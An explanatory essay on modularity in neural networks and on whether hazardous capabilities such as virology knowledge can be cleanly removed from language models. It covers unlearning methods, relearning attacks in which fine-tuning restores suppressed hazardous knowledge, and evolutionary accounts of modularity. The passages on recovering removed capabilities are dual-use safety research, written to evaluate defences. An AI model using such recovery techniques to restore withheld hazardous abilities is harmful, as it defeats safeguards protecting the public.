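# When Training Makes Dangerous Capabilities Separable and Removable

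## What modularity and clean removal mean

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely independently of one another. Bodies are modular, which is why a surgeon can replace a kidney and leave the lungs alone. Brains and networks of interacting genes are modular too, but biologists still disagree about why, because simulated evolution readily produces networks that work well without separate parts. The same puzzle arises with artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, where it has practical consequences. A developer can cut out a dangerous capability if it occupies its own part of the network, but otherwise the cut will probably damage something the developer wanted to keep.

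A large language model, a neural network that produces text, might be trained on ordinary biology and also on some hazardous virology. It could then explain to a student how a cell copies its DNA, but it could also give real help to someone trying to make a weapon out of a virus. The developer wants to delete only the hazardous ability. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe this as a dual-use dilemma, because much of what a vaccine maker needs to know also helps a weapon maker, and a developer who cannot separate the two must release both or withhold both. They informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, point out that hazardous and general knowledge share the same weights, so it is not at all obvious that the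 two can be separated.

### How a network learns and how it evolves

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, and passes on a number computed from the sum. These connection strengths are called weights (or parameters), and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes only the weights, so whatever the model learns is somehow stored in them.

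Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model the loss on a passage is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that in fact came next. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Gradient descent uses the list to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

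new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the loss with that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats many times, each time with a fresh batch of examples. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training afterwards, usually on narrower data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that this kind of training works from inputs and outputs, without regard to the mechanism in between. A weight that already helps with general biology can also change to help with virology, as long as the general biology examples don't push it back.

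Evolutionary search is a different way to produce a working network. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used it to produce small networks that take eight pixels as input and indicate whether certain patterns appear on the left and right sides. The search starts from a population of randomly generated networks. Each network is tested on all 256 possible inputs and scored by the percentage it gets right. Networks with better scores tend to leave more offspring, which are copies with random mutations in their connections, so helpful changes spread without anyone working out which changes would help. In this study, the cycle repeated for 25,000 generations.

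Most biological explanations of modularity were developed for evolution by mutation and selection, and gradient descent differs from that process in three ways that matter for those explanations. First, gradient descent changes a single network rather than a population, so no lineage can outcompete others by adapting faster. Second, each step follows the gradient downhill, whereas mutations are random and selection removes the failures. Third, gradient descent adjusts every weight at once. Clune and colleagues note that a modular network adapts more easily under mutation because the effects of a change stay inside one part. In a tangled network, a mutation that improves one job is likely to disrupt another. A gradient step can offset some of that disruption by adjusting the other weights at the same time, so modularity provides less of an advantage.

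Another difference is that mutation can add or delete a connection, while ordinary gradient descent only changes connection strengths. A weight hardly ever lands on exactly zero, so a network that starts with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next will end that way too.

### Structure, function and the score Q

A module is a part of a network that specialises in a function, exchanges information with other parts only when needed, and mostly doesn't rely on them, as Salatiello (2026) describes it in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. This definition combines a claim about how the parts are connected with a claim about what each part does, and a network can satisfy either without the other.

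A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. It is functionally modular if different parts of it do different jobs. Researchers usually show functional modularity by ablation, which means disabling chosen units or parameters, most simply by setting them to zero, and seeing which tasks the network then does worse on. Neurologists reason in the same way when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of injuries to it.

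The standard score for structure is Q, which network scientists devised in order to find communities in social and biological networks. Simply counting the connections between groups won't do, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains, because putting every unit into one big group leaves no connections between groups at all, and that division is worthless. A good division has fewer connections between its groups than chance would give. So Q takes the share of connections that fall inside groups and subtracts the share that would fall there if the connections were random:

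Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of connections inside a group, and m is the number in the whole network. A unit's degree is the number of connections it has, and d is the sum of the degrees in the group. The subtracted term is the probability that a connection would have both ends in the group if ends were paired at random. Each connection has two ends, so the network has 2m ends, and d of them are in the group. The probability is therefore (d/2m)².

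For example, six units might form two triangles, with a bridge connecting a corner of one to a corner of the other. The network then has 7 connections, 3 of them inside each triangle. The corners of each triangle have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7. If each triangle is a group, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Without the bridge, Q would be 0.5. With the bridge, putting all six units in one group gives a Q of 0, and separating one degree-2 corner from the other five units gives about −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Researchers normally report Q for the best division they can find.

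The highest possible Q for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, or 0.5 for two groups, so the two triangles' score of 0.36 is fairly high. Yet Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that networks with almost the same score can show little or no division of labour. They built networks out of two densely connected halves of 100 units and gave each half its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half could therefore identify its own digit and pass a single bit, odd or even, to the other half. At a Q of 0.35, the halves mostly did not specialise. On two of the three measures used, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49.

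This is less surprising given how many connections remain between the halves. Of the 10,000 possible connections from one half to the other, their formula leaves nearly 1,800 at a Q of 0.35 and about 100 at 0.49, while the task needs only one bit to pass between the halves. In a follow-up with halves of 25 units, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again saw only weak specialisation in networks with Q above 0.4. Specialisation also depended on things Q doesn't measure, such as how often the two digits were the same and whether the halves were too small to do both jobs. These are toy networks, but they show that structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional specialisation. Evolved networks also support this. When Clune and colleagues penalised connections, Q rose even on a task that draws on all eight pixels together and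 has no halves to separate.

The best current evidence that function can be modular without designed structure comes from ordinary language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, disabled them by replacing their activity with that from a different version of the problem, and measured the effect on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Nobody had partitioned these models, and the neurons for the different reasoning domains are side by side in the same middle and late layers.

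That separation is striking, but it is between whole domains, so it helps the developer with the biology problem less than it first appears. Within a domain, disabling the neurons for one task badly damaged performance on related tasks, and hazardous virology is surely more closely related to ordinary biology than grammar is to arithmetic. The experiment also does not show whether the weights themselves form clusters.

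There is reason to expect that a network's functional modules won't match its structural ones. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, observe that distinct functions often have to share information. In a cluttered scene, for example, identifying an object helps to locate it, and locating it helps to identify it, so wiring that kept the two jobs strictly separate would do both worse. They also found that "function" is ambiguous, because grouping units by which inputs drive them gave quite different modules from grouping them by how they affect the output. For removal, the effect on the output is what matters, since the developer wants to know what the model will no longer be able to do.

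### Three tests of clean removal

A developer therefore can't tell from Q alone whether a capability can be removed cleanly. They have to judge the removal by its results, which takes two sets of examples. The forget set represents the capability to be removed, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set out to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Their forget set was the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology, 3.7% of the text, and their retain set was everything else.

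Removal is clean if the capability is gone, everything else is intact, and modest retraining does not bring the capability back. Jin and colleagues set similar criteria and add that the developer should be able to keep a complete version for authorised researchers. Roland and colleagues similarly report separate scores for general performance, the specialised capabilities they keep, the ones they remove, and the removed ones after an attempt to revive them.

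Standard questions alone can't show that a capability has been removed, because a model can stop answering them while the knowledge persists in its weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this behavioural suppression, and classifies most gradient-based methods of unlearning (further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model) this way. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) studied two unlearning methods and found that rewording a question, or putting five worked examples in front of it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

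The hardest test of whether a model's other knowledge is intact is how well it does on subjects closely related to the one removed. A model that has lost its virology will very likely still do well on geography. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured medicine, chemistry and earth science separately from culture and history, because a clumsy removal of biology would affect those sciences first.

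The relearning test measures how much retraining restores a capability that was supposedly removed. The results can be hard to interpret because the model can also learn new information during retraining. If it answers virology questions after more training on virology, it may have kept the knowledge all along or just learned it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on some, and tested it on the others. Any answer that came back must have been in the weights already. After every unlearning method they tried, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. Doshi and Stickland reached a similar conclusion by training on unrelated data, which recovered almost all of the lost performance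 even though it could hardly have taught the missing facts.

Deeb and Roger also define full removal exactly. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning fully removes that fact, the resulting weights should look the same as they would have if the year had been 1949. This definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess, and it fits skills much less well than dates.

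For broader capabilities, the practical alternative is to compare the model with one that never saw the forget set. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each of their models needed to reach normal performance on biology. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random direction, needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without both those articles and the neighbouring sciences needed 92 million. This gap is evidence that RMU had left most of the biology knowledge in place.

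"Modest" retraining has no agreed size. Roland and colleagues retrain on about half a million tokens and say that a better-equipped adversary should expect partial recovery even from a model that never saw the material. Jin and colleagues found that 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, not meant to restore anything, raised an RMU-treated model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 44.1% to 78.3%, compared with 83.2% for the original model. Recovery through retraining is less of a concern for a developer who keeps the weights private and lets nobody fine-tune the model than for one who publishes the weights, since anybody can then retrain them.

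The three tests give different results in practice. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied several unlearning methods to one model, retrained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on a general-knowledge exam (MMLU) and on four-option hazardous cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25. CIR and MCU are additions that steer the unlearning away from the internal activity patterns most widely shared across texts. MLP Breaking is an alternative to RMU.

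| Method | General knowledge | Hazardous questions | Hazardous questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Plain RMU damages the model's other capabilities too much. RMU with CIR looks excellent before retraining, but retraining restores about three-quarters of what the model had lost. With the method in the next row, retraining restores less than a fifth. It would be hard to choose between these two methods without the last column.

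These methods adjust weights throughout a model, but deleting a whole module can fail in the same way. Suppose a model holds its hazardous facts in two places, A and B, and the layers that compose its answers use only A. Setting A to zero removes the capability from the model's answers and, if A did nothing else, leaves every other score unchanged. But the facts in B are still there. Connecting B to the output takes far less training than teaching the facts again, so a handful of examples may bring back all of them. Or A might contain no facts and merely switch on the parts that do. Either way, ablation shows that the model was using A, but not that all the knowledge was in A. Jin and colleagues found a version of this problem when they moved hazardous knowledge into new, removable parts of a model. Some of it remained in the original parts and in shared weights that the move had never updated,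 so they had to add a clean-up step.

### Five views of where separable parts come from

Whether a developer can hope to find a module that passes all three tests depends on what makes networks modular, and there are five views on that. The first is that changing goals do it. When the task keeps switching between new combinations of the same subtasks, as it has in some simulations of evolution, a network with one part per subtask needs the least rewiring. The second is that a network under pressure to keep its connections few or short forms clusters as a by-product. The third is that modularity comes from evolvability, the capacity to adapt quickly to a new goal, and from the rules by which connections change, since multiplying a connection of zero strength leaves it at zero while adding to it creates a link. Han and colleagues' results suggest a fourth, simpler possibility, that learning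 to predict sufficiently varied text is enough to separate functions without any other pressure. The fifth view is that separation good enough for removal won't arise by itself, so developers have to build it in during training. One way to do this is Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, in which the label on each training example determines which weights that example can change.

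## The view that changing goals make networks modular

The case for this view rests mostly on one study of simulated evolution, Kashtan and Alon's *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). Simulated evolution tends to produce non-modular designs because they greatly outnumber modular ones and often score better. Starting from a modular design doesn't help. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) that there are so many ways to connect two modules that one of them nearly always improves the score, and the modules soon merge. To avoid this, Kashtan and Alon kept changing the goal during evolution.

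### Switching between AND and OR

They evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two true-or-false inputs and outputs false only when both are true, and enough of these gates together can compute any logical function. The circuits had to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where X XOR Y is true if exactly one of X and Y is true. An engineer would probably build one part for each XOR and a third part to combine their answers.

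To see whether evolution did the same, Kashtan and Alon used a normalised version of Q, since the Q that a random network reaches depends on its size and its number of connections:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average Q of comparable random networks, and Qmax is their highest Q. A network with a Qm of 0 is therefore no more modular than expected by chance. The circuits that evolved under a fixed goal had a Qm of only 0.12.

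Then they switched the goal between its AND and OR versions every 20 generations. The score rose to 0.54. The circuits now had one module for each XOR and a third that computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal. After a switch, only the third module had to change, and the circuits readapted in about five generations. The modular circuit in the published example was slightly larger, with 11 gates rather than 10.

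In these modularly varying goals, each new goal combines the same subgoals in a different way. Kashtan and Alon also tested them on small neural networks, using the eight-pixel "retina" recognition task that Clune and colleagues later borrowed. The goal alternated between detecting objects on both sides of the retina and detecting an object on at least one side. Normalised modularity was 0.15 under a fixed goal and 0.35 under alternating goals, a smaller gain than in the circuits.

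When the changing goals had no subgoals in common, the populations adapted poorly and modules did not form. Circuits that had already become modular quickly lost their modularity once Kashtan and Alon held the goal fixed.

Alternating between goals also made evolution faster, which is surprising because a changing goal should be harder to reach. In later simulations of logic circuits, which Kashtan and colleagues summarise, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time evolution took under a fixed goal. So if one goal, when fixed, took 100 times as long to reach as another, its speedup from alternation was about 25 times as large.

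Studies of bacteria give this view some support. Kashtan and colleagues cite evidence that bacteria in fairly constant surroundings, such as parasites that live inside cells, have less modular metabolic networks than soil bacteria. This is only a correlation, and it has at least one other explanation, described below.

### A model that can be solved by hand

The 2009 model shows why alternation can work. A system turns a list of input numbers v into a list of output numbers by multiplying it by a matrix A. With two inputs and two outputs, the first output is a₁₁ times the first input plus a₁₂ times the second, and the second output uses a₂₁ and a₂₂ in the same way. The system is modular if each output depends only on its own input, which means that a₁₂ and a₂₁ are zero. If u is the desired output, the fitness of the system is

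F = F₀ − |Av − u|² − ε Σ aᵢⱼ²

F₀ is the highest possible fitness, the next term is the squared error, and the last term is a small penalty on the size of every element of A.

Suppose the first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). For the first output, this requires only that a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The modular choice (1, 0) meets this requirement, but so does (½, ½), which has half the penalty because ½² + ½² is half of 1² + 0². The fittest system under this goal is therefore tangled. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. The solution with the lowest penalty, (½, −½), is also tangled.

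But only the pair (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. Each condition is a line on a graph of a₁₁ against a₁₂. The system moves towards the first line under the first goal and towards the second line after a switch, so it zigzags to the point where the lines cross. The second row of A goes to (0, 1) for the same reason, and the result is modular.

The speedup has a similar explanation. Under a fixed goal, the error pushes the system towards the line of solutions at a rate of 2(2 + ε), but only the small penalty moves it along the line, at a rate of 2ε. If ε is 0.01, movement along the line is about 200 times slower. The system reaches a solution almost at once, then moves slowly towards the one with the smallest penalty. Alternating between goals removes this slow stage, because moving along one goal's line brings the system closer to the other's. The same slow movement explains why modularity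 decays when the goal stops changing.

Kashtan and colleagues also considered goals that need slightly different modules, which is closer to the case of AND and OR. The system then finds a modular structure and moves a short distance back or forth each time the goal switches. This works if each goal lasts long enough for the system to adapt, but not so long that the slow creep takes over.

The model describes evolution, but each element in it changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness. This is gradient descent with weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights. The model therefore applies almost directly to gradient training, and its implications partly count against the view that changing goals are what make networks modular.

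If the goals switch very fast, the system in effect climbs the average of the two fitness functions. Kashtan and colleagues use this average to prove that the system reaches the modular solution. But the average never changes, and a system that had to meet both goals at once would reach the same solution. The system becomes modular here because the only solution that meets both goals is modular. If the only shared solution is non-modular, switching leads quickly to that solution instead. In a larger system, two randomly chosen goals usually share no solution, and the system settles near a compromise that meets neither goal well.

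Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model can meet its goals simultaneously, and say that nonlinear systems cannot. But the logic circuits cannot because their goals contradict each other, not because they are nonlinear. If X XOR Y is true and Z XOR W is false, the AND goal requires the answer "false" and the OR goal requires "true". No circuit can give both answers to the same input, so the circuit has to change whenever the goal does. The linear model's goals concern different inputs, so they never conflict. This distinction matters for language models because their inputs usually show what the task is.

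### Several jobs at once

Some modular systems in biology have not faced changing goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) give the example of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body segments. These genes form a well-known module and do similar work in many other insects, and it's hard to believe that the demands on a fly's segments keep fluctuating in the way this view requires. They propose instead that modules form when one network has to do several overlapping jobs.

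They simulated networks of 10 genes that switched one another on and off until the pattern of on and off genes stopped changing. Selection first favoured networks that settled into pattern I. After 500 generations, it favoured networks that could settle into either pattern I or pattern II, depending on their starting state. Five of the genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

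Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the fittest network's normalised modularity score was −0.1 after selection for pattern I alone and 0.7 after selection for both patterns, with the five constant genes in one part and the five switching genes in the other. Modularity rose because a connection from a gene that must switch to a gene that must stay constant tends to disturb the constant one, so selection removes it. Modularity didn't rise when the two patterns differed in every gene, because no gene then had to stay constant. Adding a third pattern, which split the genes into smaller groups that switched together, raised modularity further.

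The requirements never changed after the second pattern was added, yet modularity stayed high for at least 10,000 generations. The need to produce several patterns is also the alternative explanation for the bacterial evidence. A bacterium in soil has to switch between patterns of gene activity as conditions change, so its network has several tasks even if its evolutionary goal stays the same.

This variant resembles a language model more closely, because a language model also has to do many jobs with one set of weights, and the input indicates which job to do. It also helps predict where the boundaries between modules will fall, because genes that switched together ended up in the same module. However, the mutations in these simulations kept each gene to an average of two or three regulators. That can't be the whole cause of the modularity, since the same mutations produced no rise in modularity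 when selection favoured only one pattern. But gradient descent doesn't thin out connections in this way, and without this thinning, selection against interference might have achieved less.

### A failed replication and a digit experiment

The retina result has been hard to reproduce. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduces work by a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, that evolved networks on the same task with the same two goals. The networks were not modular under a fixed goal, and alternating the goals made them no more modular. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference.

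The replication wasn't exact, because the team used a simpler method of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had and did not attempt the logic circuits. But Clune and colleagues did get more modular networks from alternating goals on this task, at some rates of switching. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, note that the effect appears only at certain rates and can fail in other types of network. The effect is probably real but fragile, and a cause that depends on the details of the selection method is not a promising explanation for modularity across all of biology.

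The team suggested an interesting reason for their result. If the same two goals alternate hundreds of times, evolution can favour a tangled network that happens to be a few mutations away from another tangled network that meets the other goal. Such a network may handle that one switch better than a modular network would. Modular networks should have the advantage with changes they have not met before, and an endless alternation between AND and OR contains none. (The team also considered a duller explanation, that their search simply couldn't find the modular solutions.)

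They therefore proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set. All the goals would share the same subtasks and none would repeat, so fine-tuning for a particular switch between goals would be useless. For example, a network might see two handwritten digits and have to output a times the first plus b times the second, where a and b keep changing and the network never sees them. The obvious modular solution has one part to read each digit and a small final part to combine them, and only the final part would have to change.

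A reader of the team's posts tried something like this with gradient descent and reported the results in a comment. The network saw two digits side by side and, in the control condition, always had to add them. In the other condition, a and b were random whole numbers between −8 and 8, excluding zero, and changed every 10 passes through the data. Training lasted 100 passes, and in the last 10 both conditions required plain addition.

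To test for modularity, the commenter replaced one of the two digits and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to its size. If separate parts of the network read the two digits, much of the activity should stay the same. The relative change averaged 0.68 for the control networks and 0.55 for networks trained on varying goals, over about four runs each. Some runs with varying goals failed to learn anything.

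The measure fell by about a fifth, which is suggestive and in the direction the theory predicts. But it would also fall if the whole network responded less strongly to every digit, without any separation. The commenter was not satisfied with the measure either. A much better test would have been to disable units and check which digit the network could no longer read.

The team's definition of a modular change also has a problem. They called a change of goal modular if some network that does well on the first goal could do well on the second after a change to a single submodule. A reader objected that large networks often need only a tenth of their weights to do a job. Almost any change of goal would then count as modular, because the whole solution could sit in that tenth while the other weights stayed the same. The team accepted the point. The objection is stronger for today's large models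 than for circuits of 11 gates, and it makes it hard to say whether the goals in any real training run vary modularly.

### Training on tasks in blocks

The clearest evidence that changing goals can create modules under gradient descent comes from Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. Their network has several parallel paths, each with its own weight matrix Wᵖ and a gate cᵖ, a single number that turns the path up or down:

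y = c¹W¹x + c²W²x

The input x is random, and each of the two tasks is a different fixed rule for turning x into the correct output. The network trains on one task for a while (a block), then on the other, then on the first again. Nothing in the input shows which task is current, and the tasks require different outputs for the same input, as AND and OR do.

Gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the gates, but the gates learn much faster, about 43 times faster in the main experiment. Penalties discourage negative gate values and keep the gates' total size close to 1. These penalties don't favour specialisation by themselves, because two half-open gates satisfy them just as well as one open and one closed.

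In the early blocks, both paths learn the current task and then largely overwrite it after the switch. But small differences between the paths grow. If path 1 happens to suit task 1 slightly better, it adds error after a switch to task 2, and its gate starts to close. The update to a path's weights is proportional to its gate, so closing the gate protects what path 1 has learned. Path 2 meanwhile learns more of task 2. At the next switch the paths differ more, so the gates separate faster and protect the weights better. Eventually each path holds one task, and the network adapts to a switch almost entirely by moving its gates.

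Sandbrink and colleagues derive how well this protection works. For two equally specialised paths,

w̄ = √[1 − ½ (τc/τw)(1 − c̄²)]

w̄ measures how specialised the weights are, with 1 meaning complete specialisation, and c̄ is the difference between the two gates. τc and τw are the time constants of the gates and the weights, so a small τc/τw means the gates change faster than the weights. Halfway through a switch, when c̄ is 0, w̄ dips only to about 0.99 if the gates are 43 times faster than the weights, but to about 0.71 if both change at the same speed.

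Without the penalties and the difference in speed, the same network relearned each task in every block and never formed modules, so changing goals were not enough on their own even in this favourable setting. For the same total amount of training, longer blocks produced more specialisation, within the range that supports this kind of learning. This result goes against the usual advice to shuffle the data.

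A network can also learn gating without built-in gates. Sandbrink and colleagues obtained similar behaviour from an ordinary, fully connected two-layer linear network by making the second layer learn faster and applying the penalties to that layer. The first layer divided into groups of units that matched the tasks, and the second layer selected between them. Both the difference in learning speed and the penalties were necessary.

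The evidence is weaker for nonlinear networks. One proof of concept added two gated paths to a small image network that had already learned to recognise digits. One task was to name the digit, and the other used scrambled labels, so that the correct answer to a 7 might be 8. After a few switches between tasks, the gated network recovered its accuracy quickly, while an ordinary network had to relearn the labels each time. However, the gated paths were built on trained features that both tasks shared, so they only had to separate two ways of matching labels to digits. Separating two bodies of knowledge that draw on each other would be much harder.

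### Does pretraining change the goal?

A language model's goal in pretraining is to do well on the whole mixture of text, and that goal doesn't change during training. Each batch contains many kinds of text at once, and gradient descent follows the average of their gradients. Pretraining still resembles training with modularly varying goals in one respect, because the model has to continue many kinds of text, such as recipes, proofs, court judgments and pages of virology, that share subtasks such as grammar and arithmetic.

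A network with a single weight w shows the difference. Suppose the loss on task A is (w − 1)² and the loss on task B is (w + 1)², so the loss on A is lowest at w = 1 and the loss on B is lowest at w = −1. If each batch contains equal amounts of both tasks, the average loss is w² + 1. Its gradient is 2w, so gradient descent moves w to 0 and keeps it there, with a loss of 1 on each task.

If the tasks alternate, w moves back and forth, and how far it moves depends on block length. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the current target. After many switches, the values at the end of a block of task A are as follows.

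| Training | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating, 1 step per block | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| Alternating, 5 steps per block | 0.51 | 0.24 | 2.27 |
| Alternating, 20 steps per block | 0.98 | 0.00 | 3.91 |

Alternating tasks at every step is almost the same as mixing them, just as fast switching is in the linear model. With 20-step blocks, the weight fits each task nearly perfectly in turn but fits the other very badly. A structure that can switch quickly, such as a gate, would help much only in this second case. Even then, plain gradient descent won't necessarily build one, because each step lowers the current loss and doesn't directly reward being easy to change later.

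The AI Safety Camp team wondered whether the random differences between batches might act as varying goals. This effect seems unlikely to be strong. Consecutive batches from a large mixture differ much less than A and B do, and the direction of the difference changes at every step, so most of it averages out.

The example also leaves out the fact that text usually reveals the task, as a page of virology is recognizable as virology. Suppose the network also receives a signal t, which is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and that its output is w + vt, where v is a second weight. The average loss becomes w² + (v − 1)². Mixed training now takes w to 0 and v to 1, and the network does both tasks perfectly. It never needs to readapt, so changing goals create no pressure.

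It has no separate parts either, since setting v to zero ruins both tasks. A network with one weight for each task would have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favour it. This is the biggest difference between large models and the 2009 linear model, in which the goals together left only one solution. A model with billions of weights can fit the same text in many ways, some of them modular and most of them probably not. Weight decay won't necessarily select the modular ones, since a penalty on squared weights was lower for (½, ½) than for (1, 0).

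Experiments on networks that learn several tasks together give mixed results. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to compute five functions of two numbers at once, such as a + b and ab. They scored each layer by how far its important weights mattered for one function rather than several. Without a penalty on the weights, this score rose only modestly during training and ended between 0.28 and 0.38 in the three hidden layers. A strong enough sparsity penalty raised it to 0.88 in the deepest layer, even though the goal did not change. However, these networks had to give all five answers for every input, so they never used one function while leaving the rest idle.

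Giving a network one job at a time may affect whether it becomes modular. Han and colleagues cite 2019 work by Yang and colleagues, in which simple recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves) learned many tasks and developed groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. Sandbrink and colleagues list this among the studies in which the input identified the task, so networks can form task-specific groups under that condition. That fits Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's account of several jobs in one network better than it fits Kashtan and Alon's account of changing goals.

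Developers also have a good reason to avoid long blocks of training on one task. Ellefsen and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns tasks one after another overwrites the earlier ones. The simplest cure is to keep mixing old examples in with the new. Shuffling the data this way prevents forgetting by removing the alternation between goals that this view depends on. Real training does include some large changes of goal, most obviously from pretraining to fine-tuning, but there are usually only one or a few, not a long series that keeps returning to the same subtasks. In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, modularity disappeared soon after the goals stopped switching.

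Ordinary pretraining, then, probably doesn't create a separate module for hazardous virology through changing goals. The overlapping-jobs account is more plausible for language models, but not much more encouraging for a developer who wants to remove that knowledge. In those simulations, genes that switched together ended up in the same module. Predicting a passage on how to make a virus more dangerous requires ordinary knowledge of cells and proteins as well as the hazardous knowledge, so the two are active together much of the time. If the same rule holds in language models, the most likely module is one for biology as a whole, and deleting it would also remove the model's knowledge of vaccine research.

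A developer could instead add fast gates to the model and vary the goal on purpose, by alternating long blocks of training with and without the hazardous material. Sandbrink and colleagues' results make this worth trying on a small language model. But the blocks would have to be long enough to cause the forgetting that shuffling prevents, and the gates would have to become selective quickly enough to stop it.

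## The view that costly connections make networks modular

A network can also face pressure to become modular while its goal stays the same, if its connections take resources to build and maintain. An animal has to grow each nerve fibre, keep it alive and supply energy for its signals, which take longer to travel along longer fibres. Studies of several nervous systems suggest that evolution has kept their total wiring short. Since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, neuroscientists have suspected that keeping wiring short produces modules as a side effect, and Clune and colleagues tested this idea in evolving networks. They argue that modular networks do adapt faster, but that they first evolve because selection favours less wiring.

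### Evolution with a price on connections

The networks had to report whether there was an object on both sides of the eight-pixel retina, and this goal never changed. Clune and colleagues ran evolution 50 times under each of two conditions, with 1,000 networks in each run. In one condition, selection considered only accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of the squared lengths of all their connections. Accuracy still mattered more, since this sum affected selection only a quarter of the time.

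| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with units that solved each side's subproblem perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

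The last two rows come from further runs, in which 50 networks from each condition first reached perfect accuracy on one goal and then had to meet the other.

Clune and colleagues suggest two reasons why the connection cost made the networks more accurate: networks with lower costs have fewer weights to get right, and their modularity makes them easier to improve by mutation. They also searched for the most accurate network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including high cost and low modularity, so selection for accuracy alone did not push the population away from high-cost, non-modular networks. But the accurate networks with the lowest costs were highly modular, and a cost on connections pushed the population towards them.

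Several controls support this explanation. Counting connections instead of measuring their length worked about as well, but replacing the cost with a random number did not work. Making mutations delete connections ten times as often as they added them produced neither sparser nor more modular networks. On a task made of five independent XOR problems, the cost created separate modules in nearly every run, and combining it with alternating goals raised modularity further. The evidence for connection costs is stronger than the retina result for changing goals, which one team could not reproduce at all. Still, 44% of the retina runs with a cost did not put the left and right inputs in separate modules, even though the task divides neatly in two.

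### Why a high Q can mislead

The connection cost also raised Q, though less than on the retina task, when the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, a task with no halves to separate. Clune and colleagues also found that random networks that computed nothing useful tended to be more modular when their connection costs were lower. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) confirmed this with 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections.

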